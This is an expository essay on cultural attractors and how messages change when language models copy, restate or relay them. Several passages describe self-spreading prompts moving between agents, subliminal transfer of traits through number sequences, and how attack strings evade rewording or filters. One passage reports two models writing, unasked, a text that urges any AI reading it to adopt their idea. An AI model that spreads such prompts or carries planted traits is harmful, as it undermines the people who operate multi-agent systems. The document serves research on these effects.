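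Each learner's bias can be slight. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes an experiment in which adults learned a miniature language for scenes of moving animals, each from the previous learner's output. The first language in each chain contained unpredictable variation. Individual learners had only a weak tendency to remove this variation, but it gradually disappeared over the chains.

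### Drawings, bloodletting and portraits

Scott-Phillips concludes from the drawing experiment that normal cultural transmission is reconstructive. The drawings support the narrower claim that a form can stay stable because people find it easy to produce again. Sperber chose the star and the scribble because he expected different results from them, so they provide little evidence about how much of culture resembles the star. A tune or a password might behave quite differently.

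Miton, Claidière and Mercier (2015), whose study Claidière and Sperber cite as work on psychological causes, found that many unrelated cultures around the world practised bloodletting, for different complaints and in different ways. Neither any benefit to patients nor the recommendations of famous ancient physicians is therefore enough on its own to explain why Western doctors drew blood for centuries. They proposed that something about the idea itself appeals to people.

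The researchers also looked more specifically at where on the body healers drew blood. Records from 14 cultures mentioned the location, and in 11 of those cultures healers at least sometimes drew blood from the part that hurt, such as the forehead for a headache. The researchers also had Americans recruited online pass stories about bloodletting along chains. Stories in which the healer drew blood from somewhere else turned into stories about the painful part much more often than the reverse.

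This is the same imbalance as in the folktale, and here the researchers observed it in people. Fourteen cultures are a small sample, though, and "at least sometimes" is a loose standard. Europe was also an exception, with more cases of bleeding away from the painful part than at it, so a tradition can apparently sustain a practice that differs from what people's intuitions favor.

Portraits provide evidence that spans centuries. People are very sensitive to eye contact, and Olivier Morin's *How Portraits Turned Their Eyes Upon Us* (2013) found that Renaissance portraits shifted towards sitters who look straight at the viewer. Claidière and colleagues describe this as a tendency in cultures where painters can choose the direction of the gaze.

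*Revisiting the Renaissance gaze through the eyes of machine learning* tests this finding with software that analyses faces in more than 2,000 digitised European and Japanese works. The Renaissance shift towards a direct gaze appeared again, but the trend reversed after 1600. People presumably did not become less sensitive to eye contact in the seventeenth century, so this sensitivity can't explain the whole history. A new fashion might explain the reversal, but supporting that explanation would require evidence of the fashion other than the averted eyes in the paintings.

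### Whether an attractor explains anything

The portraits illustrate a common worry about attraction theory. If "attractor" just means the form people converged on, then saying they converged because of an attractor explains nothing. Sperber accepted this reasoning in 1996: "To say that there is an attractor is not to give a causal explanation." He meant the word to describe a pattern whose causes researchers still had to find.

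Buskell, who quotes this remark, makes a different complaint, which is that even as a description the word is ambiguous. He finds four meanings in the literature:

1. a pattern in how individuals transform what they receive;
2. a point around which variants cluster;
3. a variant that becomes more common;
4. an equilibrium at which a population settles.

He shows that the two senses can give different attractors, using Claidière and Sperber's model of smoking. People in the model smoke between 0 and 30 cigarettes a day. Each new generation picks people to learn from, then adjusts what it learned towards 5 or 25 a day. If people choose whom to learn from at random, the population clusters around 5 and 25. But if they strongly prefer to learn from people who smoke 10 a day, it clusters around 10. The attractors are then 5 and 25 in the first sense, because learners adjust towards them, but 10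 in the second, because the population clusters there. The two senses give the same attractor in the folktale because nothing competes with the tellers' tendency to change four into three.

Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015) point out in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* that attraction, in the broad sense used by Claidière and colleagues, covers every case of cultural change. No observation could count against attraction in that sense, so the theory's content has to come from claims about particular causes.

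Researchers can make such claims in advance. Miton, Sperber and Hernik (2020), in *A forward bias in human profile-oriented portraits*, began with evidence that people pay more attention to what is in front of a person than what is behind. They predicted, in a claim that could have proved false, that painters of profile portraits would leave extra space in front of the sitter more often than chance. Marshall (2020) reports that such portraits became more common over time, although Psyche's *Looking at portraits with an eye to evolutionary psychology* notes that the bias was generally too small for people to notice and that quite a few painters left more space behind. The study therefore gives good evidence that the cause exists, but much weaker evidence that it strongly shaped portraits.

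The folktale could be used for a more demanding test. A researcher could measure how often people change four tasks to three, and three to four, in single retellings. From those two rates, the researcher could predict the final share of retellings with three tasks, and record the prediction before running long chains that start from each version. If the chains settled at a different share, the measured rates would not be enough to explain the result.

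Success would still not show what causes the tendency. To test whether the cause is familiarity with threes, the researcher could first give some of the tellers a collection of tales in which everything comes in fours. If it is, these tellers should change four to three less often, and chains of these tellers should settle at a lower share of three.

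## What a language model does when it passes on a prompt

The folktale calculation used two probabilities for each retelling and left open how a teller arrives at three tasks or four. With language models, researchers can study that single step closely, because they can change the input at will and, in some models, switch off internal parts one by one. The whale message, or its effect, can reach the next agent by four routes:

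1. Forwarding: software stores the text or sends it on, character for character.
2. Repetition: the model writes the text out again, token by token.
3. Restatement: the model puts the message in its own words.
4. Subliminal transmission: a disposition, such as a liking for whales, reaches the next model although no message mentions it.

Sperber's third condition requires a copy to get the relevant information from the original. The four routes meet it to different degrees.

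### Software that forwards the text

Forwarding meets the condition because every character in the new file comes from the old one. According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, some earlier self-spreading prompts were carried by shared memories that work by retrieval. The software compares the agent's current task with everything in the memory and pastes the closest matches into the context. It therefore pastes in a text about whale hearts when an agent is working on whales, but not when the agent is working on tax returns. Because the text's content affects how often the software pastes it, the text also meets Dawkins's requirement that a replicator influence its own chances of being copied.

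Most other hops also include forwarding. In the coding team that Papadopoulos and colleagues built, agents wrote to each other through a messaging tool that delivered the sender's exact words. The changes happened earlier, when an agent composed the message.

### How a model repeats a text

Most language models are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers. The layers contain attention heads, components that compare the current token with earlier ones and bring in information from some of them. Some heads, called induction heads, let the model repeat what it has read.

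Suppose the whale message gives the animal an invented nickname, Quillop, which the model handles as three tokens: "Qu", "ill" and "op". To repeat the name, the model goes through these steps:

1. While the model reads the message, a head in an early layer adds to each token a record of the token before it. The "ill" in Quillop now carries the information that "Qu" came first.
2. Once the model has written "Qu" in its own message, an induction head in a later layer searches the context for a token that carries a record of "Qu".
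3. The head finds "ill" and raises the probability that "ill" comes next.
4. The software picks "ill", and the same search then leads from "ill" to "op".

Elhage and colleagues described this mechanism in small two-layer models in 2021. A year later, Olsson and colleagues argued that it accounts for much of a model's ability to pick up patterns from its context. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues found a second kind of induction head in four models with about seven or eight billion parameters each. These concept induction heads attend to the end of a word or name and carry over its meaning as a unit.

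The researchers then disabled each kind of induction head in turn. Without its token induction heads, Llama-2-7B could no longer copy strings of random tokens, but it could still translate lists of words and supply synonyms. Without its concept induction heads, it could copy the random strings but did worse at translation and synonyms. It could copy ordinary English words in both cases. The other models behaved similarly, although the results for Pythia-6.9B were less clear.

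Disabling only some of the token induction heads turned copying into paraphrase. With 32 of them disabled, Llama-2-7B was prompted to copy a sentence from Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Pale Fire* and kept the sense, but left out "not without pleasure" and changed "in many cases" to "many times". Llama-3-8B, treated the same way, turned a short Python loop into a one-line version. Feucht and colleagues compare this to the case of a patient who read the word "canary" as "parrot" after a brain injury.

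### Why repetition can count as copying

A model can copy a prompt even though it generates every token afresh, just as a scribe can copy a text while forming every letter afresh. The third condition concerns where the information comes from, which is easy to work out when the prompt is a random string.

Llama 3 chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 128,000, so specifying one token takes about 17 yes-or-no choices, and specifying a string of 50 random tokens takes about 850. The model can't guess any of these tokens from its training, so if it repeats the string correctly, the information came from the source. The model supplies the vocabulary, much as a cell supplies the four bases of DNA, and the source supplies the order. Repeating a random string is therefore copying even by Sperber's strict standard, and so is repeating the name Quillop.

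Ordinary prose is harder to classify. After "two beats a", a model is likely to write "minute" whatever the message said, because its training favours that token. If the message also said "minute", the output alone doesn't show whether the word came from the message or from training. To find out, an experimenter would again have to change a detail, as in the test that replaced two heartbeats with six.

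### How often the copy is exact

Small error rates add up over a long text. If each token has the same probability q of being copied correctly, and errors are independent, a 500-token text survives one hop intact with probability q⁵⁰⁰ and ten hops with probability q⁵⁰⁰⁰.

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that 500 tokens survive one hop intact | Chance that they survive ten hops intact |
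|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 95% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99% | 0.7% | almost zero |

To have a 95% chance of ten flawless hops, the model could make only about one error in every 100,000 tokens. But a prompt copied with some errors can still count as a copy. At 99% accuracy, each hop changes about five of the 500 tokens, and about 450 of the original tokens would remain after ten hops. Later agents would mostly copy the errors too, which is how meme theory says mutations are inherited.

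Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, measured how often models reproduce a passage from their context without a single wrong character. They used clauses from contracts, passages from scientific papers, computer code and random strings that look like security keys. Three fairly small models gave these results:

| Model | Contracts | Papers | Code | Random keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
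| Qwen3-4B | 6% | 68% | 54% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16% | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Ministral-8B | 19% | 41% | 96% | 43% |

The low scores for contracts partly reflect difficulties other than copying, because the model also had to find the right clause, stop in the right place and put the text into a structured format. After training on examples of the task, Qwen3-8B got 96% of the contract clauses and 90% of the random keys exactly right, so most of its earlier failures didn't come from a fixed limit on copying. Larger models can have trouble too. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest of three hosted models in the study, reproduced 56% of the contract clauses exactly.

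When models made an error in the middle of a passage, they usually substituted a plausible token. In one random key, however, a model changed "IPv" (as in the internet protocol IPv4) to "Ipv". That error moved away from common usage, so it looks more like a random mutation than a pull towards an attractor.

The errors also don't fit the assumption that every token is equally likely to be miscopied. Zhang and colleagues found that models usually favoured the correct token by a wide margin and that mistakes clustered where the margin was narrow. When the researchers sampled tokens with some randomness, Qwen3-8B's score on contracts was 16% or 17% in each of three runs. This suggests that certain passages are hard for a given model to copy and that chance plays a smaller part. If so, a text passing through many instances of one model might lose the tokens that are hard for that model to copy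 and then change little. The formula would then overstate the damage over many hops.

Repetition within a text also makes it harder to copy. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy strings of about 130 to 4,000 tokens made up of only two symbols, such as zeros and ones. All three models failed on many of the strings, and their accuracy fell as the strings got longer, often to well below 50%.

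The researchers attribute this to the models relying partly on the kind of search that induction heads carry out. If the same short sequence occurs in 20 places, the search finds 20 possible continuations. Medieval scribes made a similar mistake when a phrase occurred twice on a page and they resumed copying from the wrong place. In a further test, the researchers repeated a short block until it filled 1,000 tokens and then altered some tokens at random. All three models copied less accurately when more of the repetition remained.

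They also trained a small model and found signs that it both matched local context and kept track of position. They didn't examine the three large models internally, so the explanation for those models rests on their pattern of errors. The strings were deliberately repetitive, so the failure rates would probably be much lower for ordinary prose.

### Corrections that nobody asked for

A model may also correct a text while presenting the result as a copy. Zhang and colleagues left error-ridden sources out of their tests, so the closest evidence comes from models that transcribe images of text. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a version of Qwen 3.6, transcribing historical documents from Uruguay, corrected the Spanish misspelling "avejas" (for *abejas*, "bees") but left "permamentes" (for *permanentes*) unchanged.

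Instructions reduce a model's tendency to correct the text it copies, but don't eliminate it. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) reports tests in which models transcribed documents with some of the words scrambled. Telling the models not to fix anything reduced the resulting errors by roughly 30 to 50%. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the word error rate due to scrambling fell from 2.04% to 1.07%, but the error rate on undamaged documents rose from 0.29% to 0.66%.

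Like Molly's "separate" on the blackboard, a corrected spelling fails the third condition even if the model copied everything else on the page. But these rates may not carry over to text messages between agents, which arrive as definite tokens. Letters in an image can be hard to make out, which gives a model a reason to fall back on what it expects.

### What the model adds when it restates a message

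Restatement meets the third condition for only some properties of a message. If an agent writes that a diving whale's heart "slows to a crawl, perhaps twice a minute", the figure may come from the message, but the phrase "to a crawl" comes from the model.

Some of what the model adds comes from its training. Models tend to apply their default tone, length and layout to whatever they rewrite. Companies also train models to avoid rude or dangerous language, as *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* notes, so a host model might pass on an insulting message politely or refuse to pass it on. A retelling without the insult would then reflect what the host's training permits, and would look much the same whether the original insult was mild or severe.

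The rest comes from other material in the context. In the whale case that Papadopoulos and colleagues describe, the agent with the planted enthusiasm asked its colleagues about their last "breach", meaning a moment of insight. One of them had been programming a Caesar cipher, a code that shifts each letter along the alphabet. It replied that its breach had come when it saw that the purpose of its tests was to preserve every character except those the cipher was supposed to shift. The word "breach" and the theme of preservation probably came from the message. The cipher came from the agent's own job, so an agent with a different job would have had to use something else.

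Different host models can also fill in a theme differently. In the researchers' samples from the runs on AI welfare, agents running on Gemini 3 Flash discussed a right for AI systems to inspect their own internal workings. An agent running on GPT-5.4 proposed, in a memory file, protection against arbitrary erasure of memory. Lost memories are also a prominent theme in a sample of the system prompts that started these runs, so the GPT-5.4 agent may have inherited its proposal rather than come up with it. To find out, the researchers would have to give both models the same starting text and then replace the theme of memory loss with another.

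When a model rewords a prompt, the prompt loses any effect that depends on its exact wording. Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Thought Virus* that some attacks on language models use apparently nonsensical strings, which generally stop working once an agent rewords them. Plain-language attacks can survive rewording, but a filter can detect them more easily. Some nonsensical strings avoid being reworded by making the model repeat them exactly, but according to Papadopoulos and colleagues, the model can then do little else.

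### Traits that pass through training data

Subliminal learning is the tendency of a model to pick up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues first reported it in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and largely repeats their basic experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers, train a "student" model on the remaining lists, and ask it for its favourite animal. The student sometimes says that it loves cats, although its training data never mentioned them.

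Nobody can see the trait by reading the numbers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports Schrodi and colleagues' finding that most of the effect comes from a few positions in the lists, where teachers with different traits would write different digits. When researchers exclude these positions from training, the student mostly fails to pick up the trait.

Researchers still disagree about why these digits affect the student's animal preferences. One theory is that a model can't raise the probability of "owl" without also raising that of certain numbers. However, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites later work in which the transfer didn't need this link.

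The effect is most reliable when teacher and student derive from the same model, though *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that a trait can pass between different models if the teacher answers a broad enough range of questions. The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained a small add-on to the student's weights, a method called LoRA, but it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student, trained with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers under the same prompt. When the prompt called it Qwen, the figure was below 1%, compared with about 9% for the model before training. Cloud and colleagues had reliably found the effect in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes them, so LoRA may not explain the effect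 there.

Subliminal learning partly meets the third condition. Teachers with different favourite animals can produce students with different favourites, so the numbers carry information about which animal to prefer. But the student already knew what cats are and how a cat lover talks, so the numbers only had to select that disposition, much as the music app selects a recording.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* mentions other experiments that show copying more clearly. In these, student models learned to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random settings. The students could hardly have predicted those outputs beforehand, so most of the information must have come from the teacher.

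The student acquires the trait through changes to its weights during training, not while reading a prompt. The trait could therefore spread from one agent to another only if the first agent's output ended up in the second's training data.

### A number that changes an answer about animals

Weckbecker and colleagues found a related effect that needs no training. They set up a chain of six agents, all running on the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and instructed the first agent to favour a particular three-digit number and to spread its enthusiasm. They had chosen numbers that made this model more likely to name a certain animal as its favourite. After the conversation, they asked each agent for its favourite animal. They discarded conversations that had mentioned the animal by name, which were fewer than 1% of the total.

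Numbers associated with lions made the first agent name lions 427 times as often as a model that had taken part in no conversation, and the sixth agent 3.1 times as often. These factors exaggerate the effect, because talking about random numbers also made agents name lions more often. Compared with conversations about random numbers, the average increase was about 20-fold for the first agent and twofold for the sixth. The difference was still statistically significant at the sixth agent for three of the ten animals tested.

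The number and the fondness for lions pass down this chain in different ways. The agents openly mention the number, which contains about ten bits of information, and each later agent gets it from the message before, so it meets the third condition. But the link between the number and lions is already in every agent's weights. Weckbecker and colleagues note that a different model might favour the same number without associating it with the same animal. In a mixed chain, such a model could presumably pass on the number without showing any fondness for lions, and a Qwen agent further along might then show that fondness again.

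The preference therefore spreads somewhat like Sperber's contagious laughter, in that the message triggers something the receiver could already do. Unlike laughter, it has an arbitrary trigger, which the agents have to copy accurately. If one of them changed a digit, the next agent might well prefer another animal.

### What decides the route

The software around a language model often determines whether a prompt is copied or reworded. It can paste a message unchanged, or it can send every incoming message to another model for rewording, which is one defence against prompts that depend on exact wording. Software can also help a model copy. Zhang and colleagues wrote an add-on that proposes the next stretch of the source text and adjusts how readily the model accepts each token. With the add-on, Qwen3-8B's score on random keys rose from 67% to 90%, and Ministral-8B's rose from 43% to 100%.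 Because the software and the model both contribute to the copying, this kind of hop falls somewhere between forwarding and repetition.

Where the model writes the message, whether it should repeat a text or restate it depends on whether the instruction asks for a quotation or a summary. The phrasing of the instruction can also matter. When Zhang and colleagues reworded their instruction for scientific papers, Qwen3-8B's share of exact copies fell from 77% to 56%. For code, one rewording lowered the score from 80% to 71%, and another raised it to 90%.

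Models also repeat text without being asked. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measured how much of the prompt reappears in the working that models write out before answering. With prompts of about 64,000 tokens, more than half of all ten-token sequences in Qwen3.5-9B's working came straight from the prompt. Shorter overlaps were common in all seven models tested, though much less so in Claude than in the Qwen models. An agent's working doesn't normally go to other agents, but these results show that a model can copy from its prompt while doing another task.

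How well a text is copied also depends on the host model, and which model copies better varies with the kind of text. Ministral-8B was much better than Qwen3-8B at copying code and much worse at copying passages from papers.

One hop can therefore involve several routes. An agent might repeat the nickname Quillop token by token, restate the heart rate in its own words and silently correct a misspelling of "whale". The software would then forward the result unchanged. Meme theory describes the copying of the nickname, and attraction theory describes the correction of the spelling. Either theory could describe the heart rate, depending on whether the agent would have written "six" if the message had contained that number.

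## Attractors measured in chains of language models

A test of one hop can show where a model got each detail of a message, but changes too small to notice in one hop may add up over fifty. To study such effects, researchers have borrowed the transmission chain, in which each participant sees only the previous participant's version, as in the game of telephone. The bloodletting experiment used the same design.

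Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind with language models, in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*. According to *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, a later study by Jérémy Perez and colleagues, the chains in that experiment had biases much like people's. For example, negative information tended to survive better than positive information, and gender stereotypes also affected which information survived. Perez and colleagues instead asked whether chains that start from very different texts end up alike.

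### Fifty hops from twenty texts

The researchers collected 20 texts written by people: five scientific abstracts, ten news articles and five social media comments. Each text started several chains of 50 hops. Every agent in a chain ran on the same model and received one of three instructions:

- rephrase the text without changing its meaning;
- take inspiration from it to write a new, original text;
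- continue it.

The six models produced 1,800 chains, five for each combination of text, instruction and model. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, all released in 2023 or 2024.

Software scored every text on four properties. Toxicity, from 0 to 1, is the estimated probability that a text is rude or disrespectful. Positivity, from −1 to 1, is based on a list of words rated for the feelings they express. Difficulty is the estimated years of schooling a reader needs, calculated from sentence length and the share of hard words. Length is the number of characters.

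One starting text was an angry message to a former friend, full of insults and old quarrels about the Vietnam War. After 50 rephrasings by GPT-3.5, the message still ended the friendship and mentioned Vietnam, but it was much shorter and most of the insults were gone. The chain of texts inspired by the message ended with a short essay praising authentic relationships, and the chain of continuations ended with a tribute to a dear friend who had apparently died.

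### Estimating an attractor from a straight line

The researchers estimated attractors from the scores alone. For each model, instruction and property, they plotted the final score of all 100 chains against the score of the starting text and fitted a straight line:

final score = I + s × initial score

The slope s is the share of a difference between two starting texts that remains after 50 hops, so it also gives some indication of heredity. The intercept I is the final score the line predicts for a text that starts at zero.

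They then treated the 50 hops as one step that could be repeated, with each chain starting where the previous one ended. If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the step brings the score ever closer to a point where it no longer changes. This point, the attractor, is at I/(1 − s), and its strength is 1 − s, the share of the distance to the attractor that 50 hops remove. Texts keep their differences if the strength is 0, while a strength of 1 means that every chain is expected to end at the same score wherever it began.

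Suppose the line for positivity has an intercept of 0.48 and a slope of 0.4 (both invented). The attractor is then at 0.48/0.6 = 0.8, and its strength is 0.6. A very negative text and a very positive one would change as follows:

| Initial score | After 50 hops | After 100 hops | After 150 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.90 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

If every hop had the same effect, each would remove only about 1.8% of the remaining distance, which nobody would notice in a single retelling. But the slope would also be 0.4 if the first hop caused the whole change and the other 49 had no effect. In that case, another 50 hops would leave the negative text at 0.12 rather than move it toward 0.8.

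Perez and colleagues partly checked for this by estimating the attractors again from only the first 10 hops and comparing them with the texts after 50 hops. The scores moved in the predicted directions, although the researchers judged the match by eye.

### What makes the pull stronger

All 72 combinations of model, instruction and property gave a slope that implies an attractor. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. The difference in attraction strength between these two instructions was probably between 0.22 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1.

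To test whether freedom was the cause, the researchers told Llama 3 8B to make changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". More freedom led to stronger attraction for every property except length, perhaps because "radical" suggests changing the meaning rather than the length. A self-spreading prompt that leaves the wording to its host should therefore be more subject to attraction than one that the host repeats word for word.

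Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other three properties, and the largest difference was with length, at 0.24 to 0.47. In most chains, toxicity soon fell almost to zero, as might be expected from models trained to be polite. However, the researchers chose only five of the 20 texts for their range of toxicity, and the abstracts and news articles presumably contained little to begin with, so the slope for toxicity depends on a few texts. A repeat with 100 starting texts gave similar results, but only for Llama 3 8B.

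Texts tended to get shorter in chains of GPT-3.5 and longer in chains of GPT-4o-mini. When the researchers alternated Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B in one chain, the attractor usually, but not always, lay between those of the two models. Differences between models could also reverse along the chain. In chains inspired by one of the texts, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one hop, but after nine hops Llama's was much less toxic.

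Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, moved some of the attractors. The researchers compared Mixtral-8x7B and Llama 3 70B with their raw versions. Fine-tuning lowered the attractor for length and raised the one for difficulty. It also strengthened the pull on toxicity and weakened the pull on difficulty. Retraining a model could therefore change where the same messages drift.

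### What the line leaves out

A straight line with a slope below 1 has only one point where the final score equals the initial score, so the method can find only one attractor. But in chains of both Llama 3 models, the positivity scores settled into two peaks.

A hypothetical example shows how wrong the estimate could be. Suppose starting scores are spread evenly from −1 to 1, every negative text ends at −0.5 and every positive text ends at 0.5. The best-fitting line passes through zero with a slope of 0.75, so the method would identify a weak attractor at zero, where no chain ends, and miss the two strong ones. If each chain instead ended at −0.5 or 0.5 at random, the line would be flat, and the method would identify a full-strength attractor at zero, where again no chain ends.

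Sudden jumps don't fit a line either. In one chain about making Chinese chess more accessible, Mistral-7B's text went from 12 hashtags to 283 in a single hop. Later versions consisted almost entirely of hashtags and short descriptions. The researchers removed such hashtags before their main analysis and discussed them separately.

More basically, the scores don't measure whether a message survived. The whale message could turn into a note about gardening with the same positivity score. A score can also change when the message survives, as when the rephrased message to the former friend lost most of its abuse but still ended the friendship. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) points out that earlier chain experiments, including this one, did not test whether agents passed on knowledge of a task whose rules the researchers knew.

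Each text had exactly one successor, as in the folktale example, so the results can't show whether attraction would outweigh selection in a population where some versions spread faster than others.

### Paraphrases that come back

Some chains settle into a cycle instead of a single form. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds. Each version tended to resemble the one from two rounds earlier. In one example, paraphrases of a sentence about the US Senate filibuster alternated between calling it a "safeguard" and a "protection".

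The researchers scored this tendency by the average similarity between versions two rounds apart, with 1 meaning identical. Llama 3 70B scored 0.60 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.86. The cycles continued when they switched between four models or four instructions. Replacing 5% of the text with synonyms after each round barely weakened the cycles, while swapping words around had more effect.

The task seems to partly explain why the model returns to earlier versions. If B is a good paraphrase of A, A is usually a good paraphrase of B, so a model that has to write something different from B is quite likely to return to A. When the researchers told the model to avoid the previous version as well, it cycled through three versions.

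The way the software picks each output also affects how strongly chains cycle. Wang and colleagues generated ten candidates in each round and passed on the most probable one. The cycles weakened when they picked a candidate at random instead. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast over 50 rounds. Chains usually entered a short cycle within a few steps when the software always chose the most probable token, but they produced many more distinct sentences when it chose with some randomness. With randomness, GPT-4o-mini seldom repeated a whole paragraph exactly, although it often repeated single sentences.

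In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-7B changed "We begin with a prologue" to "We start with a prologue" and then back again, round after round. This cycle preserves the message, because the original sentence returns every second round. The wording is stable, but a sentence about something else would enter a different cycle. Since texts that start far apart don't converge, the cycle is at most a very local attractor. Griffiths and Kalish had to exclude cycles of this kind from their proof.

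### Small losses of meaning

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) used models to translate English texts repeatedly into other languages and back, and compared each new English version with the original. Errors built up over the rounds. Reducing the randomness of the output and giving stricter instructions limited this buildup but didn't prevent it.

Some losses consistently change a text in one direction. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) reports that repeated paraphrasing of medical texts made a growing share of them sound more certain than the originals. A claim that a whale's heart "can slow" to two beats a minute might similarly become a claim that it "slows" to that rate. The new version would give agents further down the chain no sign that the original was more cautious.

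Results are more favourable for a chain of a much newer model. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 revise 50 machine learning paper abstracts ten times each. The first revision changed about 6% of the text on average, and later changes were much smaller. At the lowest randomness setting, every abstract reached a version that the model returned unchanged, after an average of 2.6 revisions. At the usual setting, 94% did so within the ten revisions.

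Wu and colleagues describe this as movement towards an equilibrium that the model prefers. But the revisions were so light that the 50 polished abstracts presumably still differed in almost all their content. The line's prediction for later hops would fail here, because the texts stop changing before they become alike.

The set-up made the content easier to preserve, because the model was given the paper's title every time and told to keep all claims and numbers. Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, checked ten of the abstracts and judged that all had kept their meaning, but such a check could easily miss a small change such as "may" to "is". The study shows that a recent model can settle quickly without obvious damage to a text, but not what would happen under looser instructions, where Perez and colleagues found the strongest attraction.

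### Models talking to themselves

In May 2025, Anthropic published a system card, a report on behaviour and safety tests, for its Claude 4 models. It describes conversations in which two copies of Claude Opus 4 were free to talk about anything. They tended to move from philosophy to mutual gratitude, and then to spiritual language, symbols and near silence. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that more than 90% of these open-ended conversations followed the pattern. Anthropic also saw it within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests in which the model had a specific task or role.

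In *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, the blogger Scott Alexander suggests that the pattern comes from Claude's character. He proposes that Anthropic trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate and open-minded, and that this made it "kind of a hippie". Each copy might then answer with a slightly stronger version of the other's tendencies until a mild leaning took over the conversation. Ko and Geiping regard this as a possible explanation of a pattern that researchers still understand poorly.

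Conversations also differ from the chains described so far because each model normally sees everything either has written. Once a phrase has appeared several times, the attention heads that copy from the context may make it more likely to appear again. Some of the convergence may therefore come from repetition within one long context, and would not occur in a chain where each agent sees only the last message.

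Other models reach different end states. In February 2026, aryaj, Rajamanoharan and Nanda published *models have some pretty funny attractor states* on the forum LessWrong. They paired copies of the same model for 30 turns, starting from five open-ended prompts such as "Feel free to pursue whatever you want." Copies of GPT-5.2 tended to design systems and procedures. When asked to discuss climbing, they ended up repeating a line about how grades vary from gym to gym.

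The researchers then gave GPT-5.2 a list of rules against designing frameworks, writing code and similar habits. The conversation began normally, but by turn 22 one copy was offering the other a branching set of choices. The rules worked better when combined with a topic. In three runs with both, the copies kept to the topic of climbing, although they analysed it in great technical detail. An attractor that is strong when a model has nothing else to do can thus be much weaker when the model has a subject to stick to.

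The researchers also tested OLMo, an open model, at different stages of its training. After 6,000 steps of training on example answers, every conversation became a word-for-word loop. Training on preferences between answers led to more varied conversations, including programming tutorials and fantasy stories. After a long period of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, four of the five conversations ended in meditative phrases. This fits Perez and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning moves attractors, and suggests that no single stage of training determines them.

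These are mostly descriptions of a few conversations per model. A reader who commented on *models have some pretty funny attractor states* roughly measured repetition by compressing the transcripts, since repetitive text compresses more. The transcripts of Trinity Large, an open model, shrank 57-fold, compared with 11- or 12-fold for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. But a model could return to the same theme in different words each time, and this method might not detect it.

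Ko and Geiping used a more systematic design. They had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns and converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its content and style. After they removed the effect of the topic, the final replies from copies of the same model tended to cluster together, in a different region for each model. The same regions appeared when the models had no side to defend, and when the researchers repeated selected debates, they ended in similar places.

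Ko and Geiping's main score for how far apart the regions are is less convincing than their plots and repeated runs. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's own replies, and they treat values above 1 as a sign of separation. But that distance already includes the spread of each model's replies, so the score can never be below 1. Two models whose replies had the same spread and overlapped completely would score 2, and four of the eight models they list scored less than that.

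When two different models debated, each tended to move towards the region where the other usually ended up, though some moved further than others. Claude Haiku influenced its partners strongly, and they picked up habits such as commenting on the conversation itself. GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. One model's habits can therefore spread to another's output, at least while the two are talking.

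In one conversation that aryaj and colleagues describe, a Claude Sonnet model and Grok invented a colour and named it. They then wrote a text urging any AI that read it to take up their idea. Nobody had asked for this text, which was in effect an attempt at a self-spreading prompt. The researchers don't report that it reached any other model. Like many of the others, the conversation dwindled to a few symbols and almost no words, but the colour's name was still among them. As with the nickname Quillop, the models could only have copied the name from what they had read, even as the rest of the conversation drifted towards a common ending.

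## Whether selection can act on what is rebuilt and not copied

In the chains of language models described so far, each text led to exactly one new text, so selection could not counteract attraction. Among agents that write to many others, one message might lead to ten retellings and another to none. If the first message was retold more often because of some property that its retellings share, selection can make that property more common, unless retelling removes it first. The outcome depends on how strong selection is relative to the changes made in retelling, and population geneticists use an equation to measure both on the same scale.

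### Two ways for an average to change

George Price published the equation in 1970. It takes any measurable property of the items in a population, such as the length of messages, and splits the change in its average from one round to the next into two parts. The selection term is the change that occurs because items with more of the property leave more descendants, or fewer. The transmission term is the change that occurs because descendants differ from their parents. Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, write it as

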